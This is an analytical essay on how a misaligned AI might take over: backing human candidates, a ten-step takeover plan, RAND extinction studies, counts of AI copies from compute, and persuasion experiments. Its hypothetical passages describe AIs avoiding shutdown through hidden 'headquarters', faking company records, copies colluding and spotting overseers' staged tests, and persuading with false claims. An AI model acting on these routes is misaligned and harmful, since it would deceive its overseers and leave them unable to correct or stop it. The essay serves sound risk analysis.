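*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* (2026), an essay about AI systems somewhat more persuasive than people, describes an AI that seeks power by picking a person, or more realistically a portfolio of people, and helping them take over a country. The AI doesn't have to appear in public, hold office or own anything. The essay says a superintelligence would probably find quicker routes, but argues that this one must be possible because humans have already taken it. Twentieth-century dictators were powerful enough to order the construction of whatever weapons and infrastructure they wanted, including, in Stalin's case, the atomic bomb.

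One objection is that successful dictators were mostly lucky. Many people want to rule a country, a few happen to be in the right place during a war or a depression, and historians study those few. If most of their success was luck, an AI with the same skills would probably fail, as most people who seek power do.

The essay replies that Lenin failed for years before war gave him an opportunity, and that an AI could wait for one too. The AI might also help cause a crisis, since much Leninist writing is advice on destabilising a stable society. The essay also notes that Lenin and Hitler wrote down their plans long before carrying them out. Such ambition is rare in the general population but much less rare among dictators, which would be hard to explain if only luck mattered.

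Finally, the AI can back many candidates, drop those who fail and give more help to those who make progress. Suppose each candidate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking power, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N candidates succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

which comes to about 10% for a hundred candidates and 63% for a thousand.

But the candidates' chances are not independent. Many of them would be waiting for the same crisis, and those in one country would be competing for the same office. Backing so many candidates would also be hard to keep secret. If each of a thousand candidates had a 1% chance per year of finding out who was behind them and telling the police, the AI could expect ten such reports a year. It could reduce this risk by posing as a consultancy or a rich donor, so that the candidates had little to report. But rich donors and foreign governments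 already back several candidates at once, and none has gained control of the world this way.

Waiting may also be harder for an AI than the essay suggests. Lenin could wait in exile, but a company may replace its AI with a newer model within a year, and the old one would have to escape or win over its successor to keep a long plan going.

### Societies push back

The essay began as a reply to a friend of the author who thinks there is "mostly an efficient market for power". On this view, if there were an easy way to gain power, somebody would already be using it and others would have learned to resist. An attacker who finds a software flaw can use it on every machine that runs the same version, but people notice that something odd is happening and change their behaviour.

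Hitler's early career partly supports the friend's view. His armed coup failed in 1923, and a court sentenced him to five years in prison. He was released early and gave an inflammatory speech. In March 1925 the Bavarian government banned him from speaking in public, and many other German states did the same. Attendance at Nazi meetings fell markedly, according to police reports cited by Selb and Munzert.

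The party then did badly in several state elections, which encouraged the authorities to think that Hitler was no longer a danger even if he could speak. The resistance had worked well enough that officials saw no need to continue it, and Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. Hitler became dictator six years later. He had also changed his strategy in prison, where he decided that the party would have to win seats in parliament, even if this took longer than taking power by force.

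This history suggests that pushback can delay a takeover for years without making one impossible. An AI faces the same kind of resistance, but a failure sets it back less if people can't trace the failure to it. In 1923, the police knew whom to arrest. If an AI's candidate fails and nobody knows that an AI was involved, the AI can try again with another candidate, and the public will have learned only to distrust the first one.

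### Presence, front men and money

Sceptics also doubt the fourth premise, that an AI would get opportunities like those of a human leader. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler inspired loyalty partly through their physical presence and partly through their feats. An AI that communicates by text or video might not have the same effect. A commenter on the persuasion essay makes a similar point about the cult leader Charles Manson, who controlled his followers with drugs and power games as well as words. The same words may work differently when they come from a large, frightening man, a small child or an AI.

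The results on Hitler's speeches weaken this objection for mass politics. If his 455 appearances won so few extra votes, an AI that can't appear in person may not lose many votes either. A leader's presence could matter more to the few dozen people closest to him, who run the greatest risks and have the best opportunities to betray him. Some people do become strongly attached to chatbots they can't meet in person. The essay cites users who have damaged their own lives under a chatbot's influence, but its author grants that they are probably more mentally ill than average, so it isn't clear that they would be good choices to run a coup.

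An AI could use a front man, a charismatic person who leads in public while it directs things in private. It would then depend on that person. A president who owes his election to an AI might decide, once he commands the police, that he no longer needs it. Historically, some people who ruled through a figurehead kept control for years, while others lost it as soon as the figurehead stopped listening. An AI that had backed several people could threaten to support a rival or to reveal how the president won, but the president could shut down its servers.

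Money raises a similar problem. Governments can freeze bank accounts, block transfers, and blockade any territory the AI somehow gained. The AI could spread its money among many people and companies, so that investigators had to find each account separately. But because it can't legally own anything, every account would be in somebody else's name, and that person could take the money. The bookkeeping AI that diverted payments to forty shell companies would have to rely on forty sets of directors, or on forged papers that a careful bank might reject.

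Better persuasion would help with all of these difficulties, but people disagree about how an AI would acquire it. One doubt is that feedback comes slowly. A Go program gets a result within minutes, while someone building a political movement may wait years for one. Another commenter on the essay suggests that AI may surpass people at mathematics long before it does at persuasion, because persuasiveness affected who had children and so evolution has been improving it in humans for a very long time. The main reply is that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and talk with millions of people, which is more practice than any politician gets.

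The essay also suggests that an AI could target the head of an AI company, which would mean persuading one person, or a handful, rather than an electorate. Such people may be unusually willing to trust their own company's AI, since they tend to expect good things from the technology. The company's models talk with close to a billion people and write code that runs almost everywhere, so whoever directs the company could spread spyware or hidden flaws on a vast scale. However, the scenario relies on a guess about a few people's characters and assumes that their engineers, boards and security staff wouldn't object.

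### A ten-step plan with nothing new in it

In 2023 a blogger tried to find out which part of a takeover people doubt most. He imagined a hostile superintelligence loose on the internet and took away everything exotic. The AI can't improve itself. It can't develop nanotechnology, control minds or make any other fundamental discovery, although it can benefit from the ordinary research that people go on doing. Its plan has to be one that people can fully understand. The plan runs as follows:

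1. Get resources, including a lot of money.
2. Get people to do things for it, in exchange for money or otherwise.
3. Use them to accomplish things in the world.
4. Stop other superintelligent AIs from existing.
5. Gather more power.
6. Repeat the earlier steps as needed.
7. Avoid being shut down when people notice, because they fail to ban computers or turn off the internet.
8. Have its human supporters take control.
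9. Do whatever it wants, including automating the infrastructure it needs.
10. Kill everyone.

He then polled Twitter users on each step, asking them to assume that the earlier steps had worked. Most thought the AI could make money and hire people. They split almost evenly on step 4, with 43.7% expecting it to succeed and 48.6% expecting it to fail. On the plan as a whole, 34.1% thought the AI was favoured to win and 49.1% thought it was not. The voters were people who happened to see his posts, so the results don't represent the public, and no poll can show what would really happen. The results are useful mainly for showing where people disagree.

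If the ten steps were independent and each had a 90% chance of working, the whole plan would work about 35% of the time. At 80% per step, it would work about 11% of the time. The voters rated the whole plan much more highly than they would have by multiplying their answers for each step. The reason seems to be that the same people, around 30% of the total, doubted nearly all of the later steps. How plausible someone finds most of the steps therefore depends on whether they believe a smarter and faster agent can generally get what it wants from people.

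Step 4 is different because it involves opponents as capable as the AI. If other AIs exist and help people, they can look for its accounts, warn the people it is manipulating and answer its propaganda at the same speed. The blogger agrees that this would be something like a fair fight and regards step 4 as the crux. Ordinary methods for stopping rivals might include sabotage, lobbying for a ban on new AI projects, or buying the companies involved, but rich and well-informed opponents would resist all of these. But rival AIs protect people only if they side with people, and several misaligned AIs might prefer to make a deal with one another.

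Step 7 depends on how quickly governments can agree about what is happening. The blogger is confident that they would fail, because many companies would be earning money from the AI, many people would deny that it was dangerous, and by the time most of them agreed to act there would be no single machine to turn off. *Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, gives slight support for this. It describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior advisers after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Among other things, they found they needed a reliable way to establish who was responsible, because the international response depended on it. That would take time, which the AI could use. But governments that couldn't agree to close the internet might still agree to freeze accounts or raid a data center, and a series of smaller measures like these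 might be enough while the AI was still weak.

The AI in this thought experiment uses human methods, but it is smarter and much faster than people and can copy itself wherever it finds computing power. If the plan is convincing, it shows that such an AI wouldn't need new methods, but not that an AI with ordinary human abilities could carry it out. Similarly, Deep Blue beat Kasparov using moves that any player could legally make, but an ordinary player couldn't have beaten him.

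### If people could do it, why haven't they?

No human has taken over the world. If known methods were enough, some ambitious person or government would presumably have used them by now, and an AI using the same methods should fail for the same reasons. One commenter on the thought experiment points out that the modern world seems very easy to damage, yet people damage it much less than one would expect. Anyone who can't explain the difference, the commenter says, has a "giant gaping hole" in their model of the world.

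Few people seize power, partly because very few try. Most don't want power badly enough to give up everything else for it. Those who want it that badly have only one body, spend much of each day eating and sleeping, and eventually die. They fear prison. They need accomplices, who may be incompetent, and people attracted by power are especially likely to betray each other. A plan that starts to succeed also attracts enemies, who may be stronger than the planner realised.

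An AI would escape some of these limits even at human level. It doesn't sleep, and if power serves its goals, it may have no other interests to distract it. Prison wouldn't deter it, though the threat of being shut down or retrained might. It could escape the other limits only with an advantage in speed or numbers. A single copy running at human speed has about as many working hours as two or three people, and it needs accomplices as much as they do. Many copies with the same goals would need fewer accomplices, except for physical tasks that require people.

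Any AI that depends on people would still have to deal with enemies and unreliable helpers. The reply to the objection that "someone would have done it" is therefore good for a fast AI with many copies, but fairly weak for a single AI at human level. Such an AI might still do as much harm as a capable criminal or demagogue, which can be a great deal, but no such person has ever taken over the world and kept it.

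### How far known weapons reach

RAND's 2025 paper *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines how an AI might cause extinction using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explains the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

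They concluded that nuclear weapons probably couldn't kill everyone. The nine nuclear states have more than 12,000 warheads, but people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. A war that used every warhead would still be a catastrophe on a scale nobody has seen.

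The team couldn't rule out pathogens as a way to cause human extinction. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. He believes a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. But communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to find these survivors and kill them by some other means.

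Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction either, in the team's view, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that this was a true extinction threat and might refute their hypothesis. They were less clear about what an AI would contribute. The AI would have to organise manufacturing on an enormous scale and hide the purpose of this work from international monitors for years.

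According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

- the objective of causing it, since none of the scenarios could happen by accident
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to deceive them about what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain its machines were gone

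Only the third depends mainly on skill with people, and a sufficiently persuasive AI might use it to get the second. The team also noted that an AI could combine methods, so no single one would have to reach everybody. A society that had already collapsed would also be more vulnerable to the next disaster, whether or not the AI caused it.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the study set too high a threshold for danger. Conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction, if it wanted to at all. The Observatory also sees no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three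 kinds of threat RAND chose.

One reader of the reply objects that it changes the subject from extinction to loss of control, and fails to name a fourth method that RAND missed. Both criticisms are fair, but loss of control could make extinction easier. RAND's pathogen scenario looks difficult partly because people hide and fight back, and they would be less able to do either under a government that the AI already controlled. The Dutch example is weaker evidence that an AI could take power than the ratio of deaths suggests, because the Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could have bombed other cities. An AI would first have to acquire a force that people found equally convincing.

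An AI with only known methods would also need human workers until robots could maintain the power stations and data centers it runs on. If a pandemic killed most of humanity today, these would almost certainly stop, and the AI would stop with them. The AI would have to hold on to power until robots could replace those workers, which human methods don't guarantee. Hitler's dictatorship, for example, lasted twelve years before the armies of other countries ended it.

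## Many copies of a human-level AI

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky considers what several hundred million human-level AIs could do. Each would have the skills of a highly paid professional, such as a scientist, software engineer or financial trader, and none would be drastically cleverer than the people opposing it. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that if those humans would be alarming, a population of AIs without bodies should be too.

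### Where the copies come from

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A language model learns from trillions of tokens, the words and parts of words that it reads and writes, while a single copy at work gets through a tiny fraction of that number in a day. When training ends, the developer still has the machines and can use them to run copies. To count the copies, we divide the operations spent on training by the operations one copy needs in a year:

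copies running for a year = training operations ÷ (operations per second per copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky's footnotes put training at 10^30 operations and running at 10^14 operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the sum is

10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million

Karnofsky puts the number of copies at about 300 million. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies would also work nights and weekends. Running at human speed for all 168 hours of the week, they would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion people with 40-hour jobs.

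Both inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, partly by comparing it with the brain. Karnofsky assumed that such an AI would arrive fairly early, around 2036. He also assumed that running each copy would take about a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, which raises the number of copies. But he notes that the report's central assumptions together would give an even higher number, at a later date.

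A weakness of the formula is that it treats the two inputs as independent. A language model of any size uses about a third as many operations to produce a token as to learn from one. In the time that training took, the same machines could therefore produce about three times as much text as the model learned from. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on the same text, training takes ten times as much computation, but so does running each copy, and the number of copies stays the same. That number rises only if the model learns from more text or more practice, or if developers find ways to run it with less computation.

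### What today's machines could run

Training runs are still much smaller than Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 2,000 times less than Karnofsky's 10^30. If each copy needed as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, that would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, quotes an estimate of similar size for an earlier model: the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at once, each producing ten words a second.

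But training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach 10^30 operations around 2030, several years earlier than Karnofsky supposed.

Developers also have many machines besides those they use for training. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates what OpenAI could have run in 2025. The company's hardware for running models was equivalent to roughly 480,000 top-end chips, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. Each GPT-5 token probably took 100 to 600 billion operations. Epoch used these figures and the number of messages ChatGPT sends to arrive at about 19 trillion tokens a day.

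The number of tokens in a day's work is much less clear. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in eight hours. On that basis, OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A working day would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI would have had the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

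Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run each copy, 10^14 operations per second, agrees well with this. At that rate, OpenAI's machines could have run about 1.2 million copies around the clock, matching the total working hours of 3.5 million people on eight-hour days. That is within a factor of two of Epoch's central estimate, although Epoch's range is so wide that most plausible estimates would fall within it.

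More recent estimates cover the whole world. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's AI chips in early 2026 could run about 6.8 million AI workers at once, assuming that each worker produces 100 tokens a second and that 60% of the chips are available for running models. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to estimate how many sessions of a top model the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run at once. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, they get about 1.9 billion.

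| Estimate | Machines counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | One developer's training machines, around 2036 | About 300 million copies for a year |
| The same formula with Grok 4 | One developer's training machines, 2025 | About 160,000 copies for a year |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's machines for running models, 2025 | The work of about 7 million people |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | The world's AI chips, early 2026 | About 6.8 million workers at once |
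| Li and Bye | Chips made worldwide from 2025 to 2027 | The hours of 140 to 700 million full-time workers |

Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions of copies therefore looks plausible before 2030 if the copies run on all the world's computers, but not yet if they run only on a single developer's. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

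These figures also count hours of work on tasks the AIs can already do. Epoch stressed in 2025 that OpenAI could not yet replace seven million employees, because people could do many things that AIs could not, however much computing power they had. The estimates describe how many human-level AIs there could be if someone trained one that cost about as much to run as today's models.

### Dividing the work

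Seven million people who all do the same thing achieve little more than one of them. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) makes this point about research. A factory that doubles its machines and staff can make twice as many robots, but if two research teams write the same paper, the second copy is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed things up only if someone can divide the problem, keep the teams from repeating each other and put the results together. Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones, however many researchers there are.

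Copies of an AI can share notes and results without years of training, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually make the copies more varied than a human team. But copies that think differently might also come to want different things, and Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies sharing the same goals.

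Some large tasks already divide well among many agents. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the agents' task was to write a version that a program could check line by line. Such a proof splits into many smaller statements. Once the program has accepted one, every other agent can rely on it without trusting the agent that wrote it.

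A takeover has no such checker. If one copy reports that it has won over a general, the others can't run a program to find out whether the general is lying. So the proof is good evidence that many agents can work together on a problem with exact rules, but weaker evidence that they could run a conspiracy. It also shows how hard it may be for people to monitor many agents, since one researcher can't read everything that dozens of them write, and thousands would write much more.

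### Shared goals and trust

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs have the same aims and coordinate. Whether copies of the same model want the same thing depends on the kind of goal they have. Ten thousand copies of the bookkeeping AI from the earlier examples will work together if they all want one particular company to be rich, but they will be rivals if each wants money in its own account. Rivals can still join forces against a common obstacle, as human revolutionaries often have, but they may fight over the gains and betray one another to the police.

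Even copies that agree have to coordinate. Karnofsky suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other. But an investigator could also open an account, pose as a copy and ask about the plan. Developers could exploit more sophisticated ways of building trust too. If AIs could inspect each other's programs to see which were loyal to the plot, developers could use the same technique to check the AIs' loyalty to them.

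Copies might not need to exchange messages, however. Because they reason alike, each could choose an event, such as a war or a long power failure, as the signal to revolt and expect the others to choose the same one. But this similarity would also help the overseers, who could stage an opportunity to revolt for one copy and, if it joined in, learn something about all the others. This works only if the copy doesn't recognise the test, because otherwise it would behave well and wait for a real opportunity.

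Karnofsky expects some individual AIs to be caught stealing or lying, but he doubts that these warning signs would lead the world to stop using AI. In his scenario, most of the AIs behave well while their numbers grow, much as would-be revolutionaries avoid attacking the government until they see a chance of winning. The scenario is plausible if the early incidents look like ordinary faults, but less so if investigators find the same model planning the same thing in several companies.

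### Money and machines

Copies need chips and electricity, and Karnofsky expects the AIs to pay for more of both by working. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that renting cloud machines for one AI worker costs about $510 a month. A copy that earned $3,000 a month from remote work could pay for itself and nearly five others. If all six earned the same amount, they could support about 35 the next month.

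Growth like this would soon meet obstacles. A million new bookkeepers would push down the price of bookkeeping. Chips are also scarce, and the makers of high-bandwidth memory had already sold everything they could produce in 2026. Half of the world's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins chips to their memory, would support only about 75 million AI workers. A rich AI would have to outbid the world's largest companies for chips, and they would notice a new customer on that scale.

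The reply is that the AIs could get more out of existing machines. This is already happening quickly. Epoch AI's measurements show that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Karnofsky expects a large population of AIs to speed this up by researching efficiency. Trammell's point about dividing the work applies to that research too, so a thousand times as many researchers would not make it a thousand times faster.

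### Rival AIs

Many companies and governments will have powerful AIs, and these might keep each other in check. If a misaligned model ran on a tenth of the world's machines and trustworthy models ran on the rest, the trustworthy copies would outnumber the misaligned ones nine to one.

Karnofsky answers that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate. The outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. This follows from his assumption, but the assumption is a strong one. Copies of one model may well share a goal. To side with each other, models from rival companies would need to have gone wrong in compatible ways and to trust each other more than they trusted their owners. Each company can examine its own model closely, but a rival's model usually can't examine it that way.

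Developers use similar training methods and data, so a fault in one model may well appear in others. A company may use AIs to monitor its AIs, but monitors that are copies of the model they watch add little protection.

The balance also depends on who controls the computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI computing power lies outside the leading developers, but warns that their share may grow much larger within a few years. If one developer ran most of the world's AI workers on a single model, and that model were misaligned, few other AI workers would be left to oppose it.

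### Switching them off

An AI stops when its machines lose power, and most of the machines are in a few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. A single government could therefore cut off most of it. The largest data center that Epoch knows of, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws about 1.1 gigawatts, which makes it impossible to hide.

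Karnofsky agrees that the threat of a shutdown would make things harder for the AIs. He thinks they would respond by setting up at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. Human allies could rent the site in their own names. Or the AIs could stay on a company's servers and fake the records, so that they seemed to be earning the company profits while they worked on something else. If a headquarters had enough weapons or allies, governments might also hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

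He adds that a huge population might fit in a fairly small space, perhaps underground. Its electricity use is harder to conceal. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* gives a figure of about 650 watts for each AI worker. At that rate, a million copies would need 650 megawatts, more than half of what the New Carlisle site draws. Ten thousand would need 6.5 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data center could supply. Models that use less compute would need less power. By Li and Bye's figures, a chip can run roughly 11 to 58 times as many copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro as of a top model, so a million copies would need between 11 and 60 megawatts.

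It is therefore quite believable that thousands of copies could stay hidden, but not hundreds of millions, at least with today's chips. To keep the advantage of large numbers, the AIs would have to stay mostly on machines that people own and can turn off. Being useful might be their best protection. By the time people grew suspicious, hospitals, banks and armies might depend on the same data centers, and a government that cut the power would also lose the AIs it was using to find the culprits.

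People could instead keep human-level AI rare from the start. Karnofsky thinks this creates a different danger, which he describes with Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If most of the world's chips are doing other work, one escaped AI that rents or breaks into some of them can multiply with little competition. Its early growth would look like a few people renting servers to trade shares.

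### Is this already a superintelligence?

*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, a forum post, argues that a large colony of human-level minds could be deadly even if none of them ever became cleverer. The post describes copies of a human mind that run fast on computers, share the same values, experiment on themselves and staff a great many virtual laboratories. One reader replies that this isn't human-level AI, because an AI equivalent to the whole of humanity but with perfect coordination "is literally a superintelligence". If so, the argument assumes the superintelligence it was supposed to do without.

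The objection holds for a population as large as humanity that never duplicated work or quarrelled, which would probably meet Bostrom's standard for a collective superintelligence. But Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on a population that large or that well coordinated. The United States has about as many people as his AI population has copies, and it is extremely powerful without being superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. A similar number of AIs with ordinary, imperfect organisation would also be a serious opponent, though they could lose, as countries of that size have lost wars against much smaller ones.

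Whether the danger requires superintelligence depends partly on whether "superintelligence" describes one copy or all of them together. The distinction matters for preventing a takeover because a developer who tested a single copy against human experts might find nothing unusual and conclude that the model was safe. The danger would come from how many copies the developer ran, how well they worked together and what they had permission to do.

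Another argument for a lower bar is that humans control other mammals, seemingly through better thinking rather than strength. An AI that surpassed people in enough important fields might gain similar control over them without being vastly superior at everything. But humans are far cleverer than any other mammal, and a human-level AI by definition has no such lead over people. The comparison therefore supports worry about AIs that are better than people in some fields, while the case for worrying about AIs that only equal people has to rest on numbers, speed and organisation.

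The claim that such AIs "could" defeat humanity may mean that they would win if they tried, or only that they would have a real chance. Karnofsky's sketch makes the weaker claim believable. For the stronger claim to hold, the AIs would have to solve every problem described above, including some, such as hiding from a shutdown, that get harder as their numbers grow.

It's uncertain how fast a human-level AI would work. The same reader points out that the first one could be far slower than a person, because a developer might build it long before it could run at a reasonable pace. Current models aren't that slow. At 100 tokens a second, they produce text about twelve times as fast as people think, but by the token counts from the software tasks, that rate amounts to between a third and three and a half times the pace of a human worker. In early 2026, AIs were often slower than people at clicking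 through ordinary desktop programs, since they took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

Even if the first human-level AI is slow and expensive, the number of copies could grow without the AI becoming any smarter. Suppose a developer can afford only 10,000 copies at first. If the cost of running them kept falling 13-fold a year, the same budget would pay for about 1.7 million copies two years later.

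## Speed and knowledge in persuasion

Most of the plans described so far depend on persuading people. To succeed, an AI might need insight into people that no human has, or it might only need to do what good persuaders already do, but faster.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closest to testing which of these is true. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people, and registered their plans for each experiment before collecting any data.

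### A contest with expert persuaders

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten statements about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A program then matched them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. They exchanged text messages for up to ten turns, typically over about 14 minutes, and then the participant rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The measure of persuasion was how much further opinions moved than in the control group. For example, if agreement averaged 50 in the control group and 58 among otherwise similar people who had talked with debaters, the debaters' effect was 8 points.

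The AIs were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were told to persuade by providing information, the method that earlier research had found to work best.

Four groups of people competed with them:

- **Laypeople.** These were 132 ordinary members of an online survey panel, with no preparation.
- **Selected laypeople.** These 87 people were the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament that started with 1,154 entrants.
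- **Elite debaters.** All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten statements themselves, picking those they expected to argue best, and did about eight hours of paid research.
- **Professional canvassers.** These 19 people worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received the statements a week in advance.

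The best four persuaders in each of the last three groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Even the most persuasive person in the first two experiments had a smaller estimated effect than the AI, 9.9 points versus 13.9. Among participants who began by opposing a statement, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% in the human groups.

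People's long evolutionary head start in persuasion hasn't kept them ahead of AI, at least in short text conversations between strangers.

### Slowing the AI down

A second experiment tested whether the debaters had lost because they had never seen how the AI argued. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the participant, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance.

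In the same experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a constrained AI, which had to match the debaters' average message length and response time from the first experiment, at least approximately. Those debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words in less than a second. The normal AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The constrained AI's estimated advantage over them was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

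| Persuader | Words per message | Delay | Factual claims per conversation | Points behind the normal AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | About 3 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | About 5 | 4.1 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 seconds | About 12 | 4.2 |
| Normal AI | 294 | Under 1 second | About 37 | – |

(The debaters are further behind here than in the first table because this comparison uses only AI conversations from the same experiment. Their numbers of claims follow from the finding that coaching added about 1.6 claims, an increase of 54%.)

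In terms of the three cases at the start, the AI used a human method at superhuman speed. It won by giving people facts and arguments, as trained debaters do, and its lead came from how much it could write in the time available. Longer conversations don't explain the lead, since the normal and constrained versions both averaged about six and a half turns.

The constrained AI still had everything it had learned about law, economics and history, but it did no better than people who had spent about 16 paid hours preparing ten topics they chose. Its broad knowledge might matter more if a topic came up without warning, or if each listener's job called for different expertise, but the experiment didn't test this. The constrained AI was about twice as persuasive as the laypeople, who had no time to prepare. That gap could reflect knowledge, skill at arguing, or both.

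The confidence interval leaves room for a difference of about a point in either direction. The constraint also changed the length and the delay together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the chat program stopped the human persuaders from pasting text or starting to type before their partner had replied, which put them at a disadvantage. Outside the experiment, a campaign office could write hundreds of paragraphs in advance and send whichever fitted, so people with quite simple tools might get some of the AI's speed.

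Speed can also help only so much within one conversation, because the other person has to read the messages. Most adults need more than a minute to read 294 words, and if an AI sent ten times as much, the other person would probably stop reading. Running more copies avoids this limit. A debater who talks with one person at a time could hold about 34 conversations of 14 minutes each in an eight-hour day. A thousand copies of the constrained AI could hold a thousand conversations at once, each about as persuasive as a coached debater's.

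### Why writing more helps

Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that the AI fits more factual claims into a conversation. Across 13 sets of conversations, grouped by type of persuader and AI model, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Once they allowed for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI or a human made no clear difference. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Those who talked with the constrained AI gave ratings about 12 points lower, out of 100, for the strength of its arguments and for how much they felt they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much.

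The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did, and participants were hardly any more suspicious of partners who told them more falsehoods. This would help a misaligned AI, which can produce dozens of false statistics in the time it takes the listener to read one, while a human liar has to think up and type each one.

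It isn't clear why more claims help. Each one might add a little persuasive force, or a long list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its claims.

But the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive, so the debaters must have done something else well.

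A comparison of AI models from four companies gives another reason for doubt. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The topics were a $15 federal minimum wage in the United States and cheaper in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. In the first experiment, AI conversations raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, they raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign advertisement from an earlier study. However, people spent far more time with the AIs, since the videos lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation had seven turns.

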